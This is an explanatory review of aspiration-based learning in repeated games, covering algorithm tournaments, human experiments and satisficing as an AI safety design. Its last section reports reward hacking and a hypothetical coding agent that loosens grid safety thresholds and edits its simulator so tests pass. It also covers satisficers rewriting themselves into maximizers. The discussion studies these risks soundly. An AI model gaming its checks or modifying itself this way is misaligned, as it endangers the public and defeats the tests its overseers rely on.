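| Algorithm | Average rank | Best and worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 | 1, 2 |
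| Satisficing among experts without step 1 | 6.4 | 3, 10 |
| M-Qubed | 13.2 | 3, 21 |
| WoLF-PHC | 14.2 | 11, 18 |
| Exp3 | 17.2 | 6, 25 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 17.6 | 9, 25 |

M-Qubed had the fourth-highest average payoff in the longest matches but only the 14th-highest in the shortest, because it learns slowly. Win-stay, lose-shift fell from ninth in the shortest matches to 24th in the longest, as other algorithms had more time to adapt to it.

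S++ can settle on an unequal split. In Chicken, it first tries to get the larger payoff and keeps taking it if the partner gives in. If the partner resists, as another S++ player does, it turns to fair cooperation. Against an opponent that never gives in, S++ learns to accept the smaller payoff, which limits its losses but lets the opponent take most of the gain.

These contests, held between 2008 and 2018, did not include agents built on large language models or opponents trained to steer a learner over time, like Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper. A high ranking is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm would be safe against such opponents.

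### S++ with people

S++ was less successful with people. In a first study of four games lasting at least 50 rounds, S++ and its human partners reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. People paired with each other did not cooperate consistently either.

Crandall and colleagues then added messages to S++, creating S#. Before each round, S# can send ready-made phrases, such as proposals and threats, that match its current strategy. It also reads its partner's proposals and favors experts whose plans fit them. If none of those experts could meet its aspiration, it disregards the proposal. Without messages, S# is identical to S++.

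In the last of three further studies, 66 participants played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a game that rewards taking turns. The screen did not show whether a partner was a person or a program. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both when people played each other and when they played S#. Participants could not reliably tell S# from a human, although it sent more threats and expressions of hate than people did, and less praise.

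Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did, and more than a person paired with S#. Even without messages, pairs of S# did as well as people who could talk to each other. Crandall and colleagues attribute the difference to S# rarely abandoning cooperation once it was established and usually doing what it had said it would do. Many people broke off a cooperative run, which almost always lowered their own payoffs, and a sizable share broke promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had been as loyal and honest.

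The first of these habits comes from satisficing, and it may be a weakness because a partner can predict it. *Cooperating with machines* tested S# with ordinary participants who had no special incentive to look for ways to exploit it. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* later used S# to control a robot in 15-round games with people, partly because S# adapts quickly.

### Learners among players who do not learn

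The evolutionary contests above included every algorithm from the start. In *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011), Tanabe and Masuda asked whether learning could spread in a population that began with no learners. They simulated 500 players using Masuda and Nakamura's rule in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0. Each player inherited a starting aspiration and a value of λ, and both could mutate slightly. At first all aspirations were fixed below zero, so every payoff satisfied the players, and they began by defecting.

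In each generation, all players met each other for 200 rounds and carried out the wrong action 2% of the time. One of two randomly chosen players then copied the other, and the model was usually the player with the higher payoff. Cooperation evolved in three stages.

1. Learning spread. The average λ fell from 1 to below 0.9 within about 26,000 generations.
2. Starting aspirations rose slowly and passed 2, the payoff from mutual defection, after about 376,000 generations on average. This is less extreme than it sounds, because only one player changed per generation, or about 750 changes for each member of the population.
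3. Once most players started with aspirations above 2, they cooperated almost at once. Learning became slightly harmful around this point, and λ rose again.

The first stage depends on errors. Without them, two learners who start by defecting would defect forever. If one cooperates by mistake, both players' aspirations can rise above 2, and mutual defection then no longer satisfies either of them. Tanabe and Masuda showed that one error is enough if λ² exceeds 2/3, or λ exceeds 0.82. With the running game's payoffs, λ would only need to exceed 0.58.

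Players who do not learn cannot make this transition gradually. When a single win-stay, lose-shift player enters a population with fixed aspirations between 0 and 2, it averages 1.6 while the others get 2 from each other. With the running game's payoffs, it would average 1, the same as everyone else, so this disadvantage would disappear. Learning is therefore less essential in the running game than in the game Tanabe and Masuda chose.

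At an error rate of 10%, win-stay, lose-shift players no longer resist invasion by players with lower aspirations. When Tanabe and Masuda deducted a penalty for learning from players' payoffs, cooperation still evolved if the penalty was moderate, and λ moved back towards 1 once players started with aspirations high enough that they didn't need to learn. When the penalty was high, learning often didn't spread far enough for cooperation to start evolving.

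### The alternative: learning without regret

Exp3 belongs to the main rival family of algorithms, which are designed to have no regret. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the single best action against the opponent's actual moves. An algorithm has no regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero, whatever the opponent does.

This is a stronger form of security than SALT's. The payoff from any randomized strategy is an average of the payoffs from single actions, so the best single action does at least as well. A player without regret therefore earns, in the long run, at least what it could have guaranteed by randomizing.

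The same no-regret property rules out sustained cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In the running example, defecting earns one point more than cooperating against either move, so a player's regret equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated. The share of rounds in which a no-regret player cooperates must therefore shrink toward zero, even with a partner who would have rewarded it for cooperating. Two such players end up averaging 1 point each per round. Two S-algorithm players who always cooperate earn 3 each per round, but each player's regret grows by one point every round.

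Regret calculations treat the opponent's moves as fixed. They count the 4 points a round that a player would have earned by defecting against a cooperator, regardless of how long the partner would have kept cooperating. Crandall proposed measuring "disappointment" instead. Minimizing disappointment is the same as maximizing payoffs, but no algorithm can guarantee eliminating it in general.

Ignoring the partner's reactions does little harm when the players' interests coincide. In the random common-interest games of the 2011 tournament, the no-regret algorithm GIGA-WoLF averaged 0.965 and the S-algorithm averaged 0.945.

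No-regret learners can also be manipulated. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that, under mild assumptions, an opponent can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. This value is the most the opponent could get in a single round by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a randomized one, and letting the learner choose the best reply. In the example of the two friends who want to meet but prefer different events, if one always goes to the concert, a no-regret partner learns to go there too. The partner then gets 2, while the stubborn friend gets 3.

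An opponent can sometimes do even better against *mean-based* learners, which almost always play whichever action has the highest total payoff so far. Exp3 and several other popular algorithms are mean-based. The following game shows how, with the opponent's payoffs listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0. To make Right a best reply, it would have to play Up at least half the time, and its losses from Up would then cancel its gains from Down. Over 1,000 rounds, however, it can do this:

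1. It plays Up for 500 rounds. The learner settles on Left, and the opponent gets 0. Left's total record is now 50, Right's is 0 and Middle's is −500.
2. It plays Down for the other 500 rounds. Left's record drops below 0 after 50 rounds, so the learner moves to Right. Middle would now pay 1 a round, but its record only recovers to 0 at the very end.

The opponent earns 2 points in each of about 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 a round over the whole match. The learner earns 0 in total and has no regret, because it would not have earned more by playing the same action in every round.

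An S-algorithm player with λ = 0.99 would escape this trick. After settling on Left with an aspiration near 0.1, it would become dissatisfied as soon as the opponent switched to Down, and would almost always find Middle within a few rounds. It escapes because it forgets old payoffs, although this also makes it vulnerable to pumping elsewhere.

A stricter standard, *no swap regret*, also blocks the trick. An algorithm meets it if it could not have gained by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. The learner above fails because it would have earned about 450 more points by playing Middle whenever it played Right. Deng and colleagues proved that, in the long run, no opponent can earn more than its Stackelberg value per round against a learner with no swap regret. With only two actions, no regret implies no swap regret, so no-regret learners already have this protection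 in the running game, the prisoner's dilemma. But the opponent's Stackelberg value there is 1, because the learner's best reply to any commitment is to defect. Opponents therefore cannot exploit such a learner, but they also cannot cooperate with it for long.

In zero-sum games, an opponent's average advantage per round over a no-regret learner must shrink toward zero, although the total advantage can keep growing. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) studied whether random errors in the learner's payoff records remove the total advantage. They found that an opponent who knows the learner's rule and can predict its average response can often still achieve a total gain that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds. The best way to manipulate a learner may be hard to compute in practice. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against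 Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) examine this difficulty.

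## Laboratory evidence on whether people learn this way

People may cooperate for reasons unrelated to aspirations. They may copy a partner, care about fairness, or work out that cooperation will earn them more in the long run. To find out how much people learn from their own payoffs, experimenters often withhold other information.

One of the simplest tests is the mutual fate control game, in which each player's choice affects only the partner's payoff. Suppose each player has two buttons, one that gives the partner a point and one that gives nothing. Two win-stay, lose-shift players will start rewarding each other after at most two rounds. If neither gets a point, both switch. If only one gets a point, the other switches, so neither gets one in the next round, and then both switch. Mitropoulos (2000), in *Learning under minimal information*, points out that standard reinforcement learning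 does not predict this outcome, although psychologists had found some tendency towards it in earlier experiments.

### Pairs that learn to collude

Players who choose a quantity can apply a similar rule to the direction of their last change. Under *win-continue, lose-reverse*, which Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler proposed, a player who has just raised its output raises it again if it earned more and lowers it if it earned less. The player's aspiration is in effect its previous payoff.

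Suppose one of two similar firms expands and the other contracts by the same amount. The price stays the same, so the first earns more and the second less. The second then reverses, so both expand. The price falls and both earn less, so both reverse and cut output. Both then earn more, and they keep cutting until they reach the collusive level. If the firms take turns instead, each sees only the effect of its own change, and they end up at the Cournot equilibrium.

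Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, tested what people do in such a market. Half of their 72 participants played in pairs and half in groups of three, for 1,200 rounds of four seconds each, with new partners after every 400 rounds. They did not know how output determined profit, but they saw every firm's output and profit from the previous round. The table shows median output per firm.

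| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| *Perfect competition* | 6 | 4 |
| *Cournot equilibrium* | 3 | 2.67 |
| *Full collusion* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rounds 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
| Rounds 1–400 | 3.17 | 3.11 |
| Rounds 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| Rounds 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |

Earlier experiments had usually stopped after 40 to 60 rounds, just before output began to fall.

Participants followed win-continue, lose-reverse to some degree throughout, but this does not explain the change, because in pairs its estimated effect was the same in the first 50 rounds as in the last 50. Their response to their rival's output did change. At first they closed about 60% of the gap to a rival who produced more and almost none of the gap to one who produced less, roughly as they would if they were imitating the more profitable firm. By the end they closed about 40% of the gap when the rival produced more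 and 30% when the rival produced less. Matching a rival in both directions punishes expansion and rewards restraint, much as tit-for-tat does. It also keeps the two firms moving together, which helps win-continue, lose-reverse lead them to collusion.

Larger groups find it harder to collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion – A Comment*, repeated the experiment with a different demand curve and fixed groups. Three of the six pairs sustained full collusion, and the other three settled near the Cournot equilibrium. None of the six groups of four colluded permanently, and their average output stayed above the Cournot level.

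Giving people more information about their own payoffs can make cooperation less likely. In *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation* (Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea, 2017), 36 pairs played a contest for 600 rounds. Effort could range from 0.1, the most cooperative choice, to 6, and the equilibrium was 3. Everyone saw both players' efforts and payoffs, and half of the pairs also saw a curve of what they would have earned with every other choice.

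| Average effort | Without the curve | With the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–25 | 3.65 | 3.37 |
| Rounds 26–300 | 2.22 | 2.93 |
| Rounds 301–600 | 1.23 | 2.62 |

People who saw the curve moved towards the best reply to their partner's last choice, and many kept doing so. Those who did not see it learned to cooperate, and they earned a median of €9.56 in the last 300 rounds, compared with €6.01 for those who did. This fits the earlier contrast between satisficers and players who best-respond. But all participants could see their partner's choices, so the experiment does not show that people would cooperate if they could see only their own payoffs.

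### Why contributions fall in groups

In public goods games, learning from payoffs seems to have the opposite effect. Contributions usually start well above zero and fall over time, but *The stability of conditional cooperation* (2020) notes that they rarely disappear. One of the two main explanations is that people are willing to cooperate if others do, and give less once others disappoint them. The other is that people start out confused and gradually learn that keeping their money pays better.

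Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, compared several behavioral rules using games that gave players different amounts of information. The rule that best explained individual choices was that players try to raise their own income. When the consequences of cooperating were clearer, players stopped responding to how much others gave.

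Two later studies support the learning explanation. According to *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, people learned to keep more of their money even when the rest of their group were computers choosing at random, so disappointment with other people cannot explain this behavior. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West (2021) analyzed 237 published games and found that people stopped contributing sooner when it was easier to learn that defecting pays.

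The same kind of learning can lead pairs to collude and groups to stop contributing, because what players learn depends on whether they change their behavior together. In a common version of the game, four players' contributions are multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally, so a player who contributes one unit gets back 0.4. If one player raises their contribution by a unit while each of the others is equally likely to raise or lower theirs by a unit, that player's payoff rises only when all three others also contribute more, which happens one time in eight. If the player lowers their contribution by a unit instead, their payoff rises seven times in eight.

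If all four followed win-continue, lose-reverse exactly, with equal steps, all would soon be raising their contributions together, and each would gain 0.6 a round. But if two never changed their contributions, the other two would each lose 0.2 by raising theirs together and gain 0.2 by cutting them together, so they would learn to cut. Matching a partner's last move can keep a pair coordinated, but larger groups have no equally simple method.

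### Moody conditional cooperation

Conditional cooperators are people who cooperate more when others have cooperated more. In several experiments where people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors on a network, participants behaved this way only if they had just cooperated. After defecting, they were about equally likely to cooperate regardless of how many neighbors had cooperated, or slightly less likely when more neighbors had. Researchers call this pattern *moody conditional cooperation*.

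In *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) produced this pattern in simulated players who could see only their own payoffs, although it looks as if people are watching their neighbors. The simulation had 100 Bush-Mosteller learners on a grid, each playing with four neighbors for 25 rounds. The learners had fixed aspirations and the steep response curve that Masuda and Nakamura used, and they played the unintended action 20% of the time. The payoffs were those of the running game, except that defecting on a cooperator earned 5.

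The explanation is easiest to see with two players and the running game's payoffs. The table shows how likely a learner is to cooperate next if it started at 50% and its curve has a steepness of 0.4, with tit-for-tat for comparison.

| Own last action | Partner's last action | Tit-for-tat | Aspiration of 2 | Aspiration of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 100% | 69% | 88% |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0% | 17% | 40% |
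| Defect | Cooperate | 100% | 17% | 6% |
| Defect | Defect | 0% | 69% | 40% |

After cooperating, all three kinds of player respond to the partner's move in the same direction, because a cooperator's payoff depends on what the partner did. Their responses differ after they defect. A learner with an aspiration of 0.5 is satisfied with either payoff from defecting, so it becomes less inclined to cooperate whatever its partner did.

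The gap between 6% and 40% is larger than the gap in the experiments, but a player who has just defected will usually have started with a probability of cooperating well below 50%. From 10%, the two payoffs would lower the probability to 1% or 8%. With errors in 20% of rounds, the player would then cooperate 21% or 25% of the time, so the cooperation rate would hardly depend on the payoff.

A learner with an aspiration of 2 is more likely to cooperate after mutual defection than after being exploited. This doesn't match human behavior, because people who have just defected generally cooperate less than people who have just cooperated. Ezaki and colleagues found this "moody" pattern when aspirations were between 0, the payoff for being exploited, and 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

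If people have aspirations in this range, mutual defection satisfies them, so they lack the main way that win-stay, lose-shift players return to cooperation. Average cooperation in the simulations fell for about 20 rounds and then leveled off. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that low aspirations may have evolved as protection against people who always defect. Such people exploit win-stay, lose-shift players and made up 2.5% to 33% of participants in various public goods experiments.

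An earlier model by Cimini and Sánchez (2014) produced the moody pattern with aspirations in the win-stay, lose-shift range instead. Its players saw how many neighbors had cooperated and learned how strongly to respond. Two aspiration models can therefore reproduce the same behavior but have opposite implications about whether people accept mutual defection.

### Testing the explanation with 200 students

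Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, tested the learning explanation on 200 students in Japan. Each student played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Half stayed in the same group throughout each game, and the other half changed groups every round. Cooperation declined over time in both games and was higher in fixed groups.

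The students' behavior differed from the moody pattern in earlier experiments. In fixed groups, they cooperated more when others had cooperated more, even after defecting themselves. Their own last action mainly affected how much they cooperated overall. In the prisoner's dilemma with changing groups, they did not respond to others' cooperation.

Horita and colleagues then fitted four models to the choices. In two of them, people respond directly to how much others cooperated, and in one of these the response also depends on the player's own last action. The other two are learning models, Bush-Mosteller and Roth-Erev. In a Roth-Erev model, each action has a score based on its past payoffs, and there is no aspiration level. The table shows the Akaike information criterion for each model, a standard measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters. Lower values are better, and only values in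 the same row are comparable.

| Game and groups | Conditional | Moody conditional | Bush-Mosteller | Roth-Erev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, fixed | 2,423 | 2,037 | 1,901 | 1,899 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, changing | 2,279 | 1,869 | 1,522 | 1,611 |
| Public goods, fixed | 1,316 | 715 | 820 | 745 |
| Public goods, changing | 757 | −160 | −218 | −222 |

The learning models did better than the moody model in three of the four cases. But this only weakly supports aspiration-based learning, because the Bush-Mosteller model fitted best with an aspiration below the lowest payoff in the game. Every payoff then strengthens the action that produced it, so the model works much like Roth-Erev, which fitted about as well without any aspiration.

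Lasting differences between people may explain part of the learning models' success. If one student always cooperated and another always defected, and neither learned anything, a Bush-Mosteller model in which every payoff is satisfactory would soon predict both almost perfectly, because it strengthens whatever each has been doing. The two conditional models use only the previous round, so they cannot build up a record of each student's choices. The students did differ somewhat in this way. Those who cooperated more in one game tended to contribute more in the other, with a correlation of 0.28 in fixed groups and 0.58 in changing ones.

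### Estimating what people aspire to

Guilfoos and Pape (2016), in *Predicting Human Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Using Case-based Decision Theory*, estimated higher aspirations. In case-based decision theory, people choose by recalling similar situations. Each action gets a score:

score = sum over remembered rounds with that action of [similarity to the present × (payoff − aspiration)].

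The player chooses the action with the higher score. Suppose a player in the running game aspires to 2, has cooperated twice for payoffs of 3 and 0, and regards both rounds as fully similar to the present one. Cooperation scores (3 − 2) + (0 − 2) = −1. Defection scores 0 because the player has never tried it, so the player defects.

Guilfoos and Pape applied this to an experiment by Camera and Casari (2009), in which people in groups of four played a randomly chosen member of their group each round. After every round there was a 95% chance of another. Mutual cooperation paid each player 25 and mutual defection 10. If only one player defected, the defector got 30 and the cooperator 5. Between 71% and 87% of participants cooperated in the first round, depending on what they knew about the others. The last column below converts the estimated aspirations to the scale of the running example, where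 mutual defection pays 1 and mutual cooperation 3.

| What participants knew | Cooperation in round 1 | Estimated aspiration (standard error) | On the running game's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the others | 74% | 10.45 (0.48) | 1.06 |
| Others' past choices, but not who they were | 71% | 15.15 (0.52) | 1.69 |
| Others' past choices and identities | 87% | 12.45 (0.74) | 1.33 |

Guilfoos and Pape conclude that people hope for cooperation without being confident of getting it. The second and third estimates are clearly above 10, but the first is within one standard error of it, so it does not show that people with no information aspired to more than mutual defection. When they set the aspiration above the highest payoff or below the lowest, the model's error rose more than twentyfold.

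The case-based model also matched average cooperation over time more closely than Camera and Casari's own statistical model, with a mean squared error of 0.0009 compared with 0.0022, and it used 15 parameters instead of 68. But the comparison was not quite fair. Camera and Casari's model gives each person a probability of cooperating, and Guilfoos and Pape rounded each probability to 0 or 1 before averaging, so a group in which everyone had a 60% chance of cooperating would count as cooperating 100% of the time. Guilfoos and Pape also fitted only the average cooperation rate in each round, which many different patterns of individual behavior can produce.

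### What a good fit can show

On the running game's scale, Horita and colleagues estimate aspirations below 0, Ezaki and colleagues' simulations require values between 0 and 1, and Guilfoos and Pape estimate values between 1 and 1.7. A player in the first range is satisfied with any payoff, one in the second accepts mutual defection, and one in the third tries to leave it. The experiments and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the evidence that people learn from payoffs is clearly stronger than the evidence about their aspiration levels, which largely determine whether cooperation lasts.

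The statistical method also matters. Burton-Chellew and colleagues found support for directional learning, in which players keep changing their contributions in whichever direction has paid off. Horita and colleagues found that this rule fitted their public goods data worse than the other four models. They attribute the disagreement largely to method, since they compared complete models while the earlier study used regressions to test whether each rule helped explain people's choices.

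Kulkarni and Brunswicker (2024), in *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation*, used aspiration-based learners as stand-ins for people when training an AI agent to encourage contributions. The agent raised total contributions by 8% to 9%. To show that the learners behaved like people, Kulkarni and Brunswicker plotted the learners' behavior beside results from Ezaki and colleagues. Those results also came from simulations, so the comparison shows agreement between models and is not evidence about people.

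Recent work has added explanations but hasn't settled the question. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* (2025) divides current models mainly into reinforcement learning models and Bayesian models, in which players update their beliefs. *Explaining human cooperation through a dual mechanism of individual and social learning* (2025) combines learning from one's own experience with learning from others. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers the intentions behind people's choices in public goods games.

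Even basic rules are easy to confuse. *The self-interest of adolescents overrules cooperation in social dilemmas* includes win-stay, lose-shift among the models it compares, but describes it as a tit-for-tat strategy. The two rules differ only after the player following them has defected, so an experiment in which people mostly cooperate gives little evidence about which rule they use.

A more direct test would change people's payoffs without changing what their partners do. Suppose a player in the running game has an aspiration of 2 and cooperates while its partner defects, but the experimenter adds a 3-point bonus. A satisficer would be content with the 3 points and cooperate again, while a tit-for-tat player would still defect.

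## Satisficing as a safety property of AI systems

Some AI safety researchers are interested in aspirations because an AI system that stops at "good enough" might do less damage than one that pursues the highest possible score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists such systems, called satisficers, among the designs that might prevent harm even if human overseers fail to notice bad behavior during training.

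1. Maximizing an imperfect objective strongly enough causes serious harm.
2. An agent that is content with "enough" pushes its objective less hard.
3. Satisficing therefore reduces the harm.

### Strong maximization and harm

An AI system's objective is usually a proxy for what people want. For example, developers can improve a language model's answers by generating several candidates and keeping the one that scores highest under a second model trained to predict human preferences. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, found that the true quality of the chosen answer first rises and then falls as this selection gets stronger. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern for school mathematics problems.

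Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a highly capable AI system could exploit more flaws in its objective than anyone can list in advance. They accept that most known cases of such exploitation have been harmless, and that designers can usually fix a flaw once they find it. In their example, a coding agent runs the software of an energy grid, and its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

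They also proved a lower bound on how much information about human preferences an objective must contain before a perfect maximizer can safely pursue it. In the simplest version, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of the others. Let s be the share of outcomes that are safe, a the chance that any given outcome is achievable, and v the chance of a safe result that people insist on. The objective must then contain at least

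(1/a) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))] bits.

If s is 1%, a is one in a million and v is 50%, the result is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, but the theorem does not establish those magnitudes. It also assumes that learning whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other, although a second version allows groups of equally good outcomes. The first premise is therefore well supported for modest harms, but for catastrophes it depends on how rare safe outcomes are.

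### How much pressure a target removes

Suppose an AI system can choose among 1,000 plans. Of these, 900 are useless and score 0, and 99 are good and score 1. The last plan exploits a flaw in the scoring, so it scores 2 although its true value is −10. A maximizer always picks this harmful plan. A satisficer that picks at random among the plans scoring at least 1 picks the harmful plan only 1% of the time. But if its target is 1.5, only the harmful plan qualifies, so it always picks that plan, just as the maximizer does.

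Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, make the same point in general terms: satisficing and optimizing coincide if the target lies between the values of the best and second-best actions. They recommend such a target because they want to find the best action efficiently. Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues (2024), in *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also use satisficing to make learning more efficient. One setting in their algorithm can place the agent's behavior anywhere between random and optimal. We therefore learn little about how strongly an agent optimizes from knowing that it is a satisficer. The second premise requires a modest target and designers who know which targets are modest.

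A target also leaves open which acceptable plan the agent picks. A satisficer that takes the first acceptable plan it finds might find a harmful one first. Its behavior also depends on whether the target applies to the average result or the actual one. An agent that needs an expected 9 paperclips would accept a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is 10. A reader gave this example in reply to Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), and suggested counting no more than 9 paperclips in any possible outcome, which would make the gamble almost worthless.

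### Finding the right amount of pressure

Marklund and colleagues also studied an agent that starts from harmless default behavior and shifts towards higher-scoring plans, with a penalty for moving far from the default. In effect, the agent multiplies each plan's probability by exp(k × score), where k measures the pressure. The table applies this to the 1,000 plans, which start with equal probabilities.

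| Pressure k | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | −0.62 |
| Very large | −10 |

Marklund and colleagues call this pattern Goldilocks' Law. They proved that, as long as some default policies are better than others, even a proxy with very little information about human preferences can beat the default under some positive amount of pressure. The proof does not give designers a way to find that amount. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization as a matter of principle.

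Too little optimization pressure also has drawbacks. According to *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), cautious methods of choosing a language model's answers often stifle the search for good ones. A developer whose competitors get better results by maximizing would have a reason to raise the target.

Nor does less pressure protect people whose losses the objective leaves out. Dixon's satisficing firms, for example, learned to collude at their customers' expense.

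### Quantilizers

A quantilizer specifies how the agent chooses among good plans. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives Taylor's motivating example, an agent that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

The agent starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a competent person might take. It ranks them by score and samples from the best fraction q of that distribution. Each action is then at most 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Taylor proved that if designers know only that the trusted distribution causes limited expected harm, no other rule with the same worst-case limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected score.

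Suppose a trusted person facing the 1,000 plans would pick a good one 10% of the time, the harmful one 0.01% of the time, and a useless one the rest of the time.

| Rule | Chance of the harmful plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 100% | −10 |
| Satisficer with a target of 1, choosing at random | 1% | 0.89 |
| Trusted person | 0.01% | 0.10 |
| Quantilizer, best 10% | 0.1% | 0.99 |
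| Quantilizer, best 1% | 1% | 0.89 |

The smaller q is, the more the quantilizer resembles a maximizer. At q = 0.01% it would always pick the harmful plan.

The protection weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step of a long task separately. With q = 10% and ten steps, a sequence of actions could become 10 billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Sampling whole plans avoids this but requires a trusted distribution over them. A quantilizer also rarely takes actions that are very rare under the trusted distribution. If that distribution is a person's behavior, and the person would come up with a cure for a disease one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 1% would do so at most one time in 10 million.

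### Targets with an upper limit

An ordinary satisficer accepts any result above its target, however extreme. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) introduces agents whose targets can also have an upper limit. The user chooses one or more quantities to track and specifies a set of acceptable expected totals. For example, the user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than €1 each. The set must be convex, meaning that any average of two acceptable totals is also acceptable.

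The method applies to tasks with a limited number of steps, and the agent needs a model of how likely each action is to lead to each result. When the agent tracks only one quantity, its target is a range of values.

1. For every available action, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach.
2. It picks an action by any criterion its designers like, and shifts the target range, shrinking it if necessary, until it fits what that action can achieve.
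3. If the shifted range lies partly outside the original target, the agent mixes in a second action that errs in the other direction. It keeps the first action as likely as the target allows.
4. It carries out one of the two actions at random, with these probabilities, and passes a suitable target on to the next step.

Suppose an agent orders boxes for a workshop on Monday and Tuesday. Each order can be for 0, 4 or 10 boxes, and the user wants an expected total between 9 and 11. A maximizer would order 20 boxes, and a satisficer that accepts any total of at least 9 might do the same.

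People in the workshop usually order 4 boxes at a time, so we let the agent prefer orders of 4. After ordering 4 on Monday, it can still reach any expected total from 4 to 14. This includes the whole target range, so the agent needs no second action on Monday. Tuesday's target is 5 to 7 boxes, so an order of 4 is slightly too small. The agent therefore orders 4 boxes with probability 5/6 and 10 with probability 1/6, an average of 5. The expected total is 9, as the user asked.

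But the guarantee covers only the average. The actual total is either 8 or 14, both outside the range. Under a criterion that favored predictable totals, the agent would instead flip a coin to choose a day, order 10 boxes on that day and none on the other, and always end up with 10.

An agent that passes on targets from one step to the next does not try to make up for bad luck. Suppose the user wants an expected total of exactly 10 boxes, and an order of 10 on Monday gets lost half the time. After placing that order, the agent can reach expected totals from 5 to 15, and 10 is halfway between them. On Tuesday it therefore aims for the midpoint of what it can still order, 5 boxes on average, whether or not Monday's boxes arrived. The expected final total is then 15 if they arrived and 5 if they were lost, which averages 10.

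With several quantities, the agent replaces these ranges with simple shapes that represent the totals it can reach. For two quantities, it finds three reference policies whose expected totals form a triangle that overlaps the target set. Dima and colleagues use the freedom in step 2 for safety. Besides favoring predictable totals and familiar behavior, they propose a measure called disordering potential, which is high when the agent could make the future very unpredictable, whether deliberately or because of a fault. If every action has only one possible result, this measure is the natural logarithm of the number of possible futures, so it is about 1.1 for three futures and 2.2 for nine.

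Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any of these measures, because that would bring back the problems of maximization. The agent should instead just make safer actions more likely. But the design can protect only what the target or the safety criteria cover. If the workshop's agent tracks only boxes, stealing ten boxes meets the target just as well as buying them.

### Satisficers that rewrite themselves

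Armstrong's objection concerns agents that can change their own programs. A maximizer's expected score is at least as high as that of a satisficer in the same position. Turning itself into a maximizer may therefore be a simple way for a satisficer that is below its target to reach it.

A reader supplied an example in which a satisficer has a reason to turn itself into a maximizer. An agent on a game show needs an expected 9 paperclips. A coin toss decides whether it gets 8 paperclips or a choice between 9 and 10. If the agent satisfices at each step, it will accept the 9, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. If it first turns itself into a maximizer, it will choose the 10 and can expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets its target. An agent that could commit to a complete strategy in advance would not need to rewrite itself, but it would still have to act like a maximizer here.

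The objection that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer is weaker when the agent can easily meet its target without changing. An upper limit answers the objection more directly. If the workshop's agent became a maximizer, it would order 20 boxes and miss its range of 9 to 11. Some readers also worried that a satisficer might build a separate maximizer to do its work. An upper limit guards against this only if the agent counts what that maximizer does, including anything it does after the original task ends.

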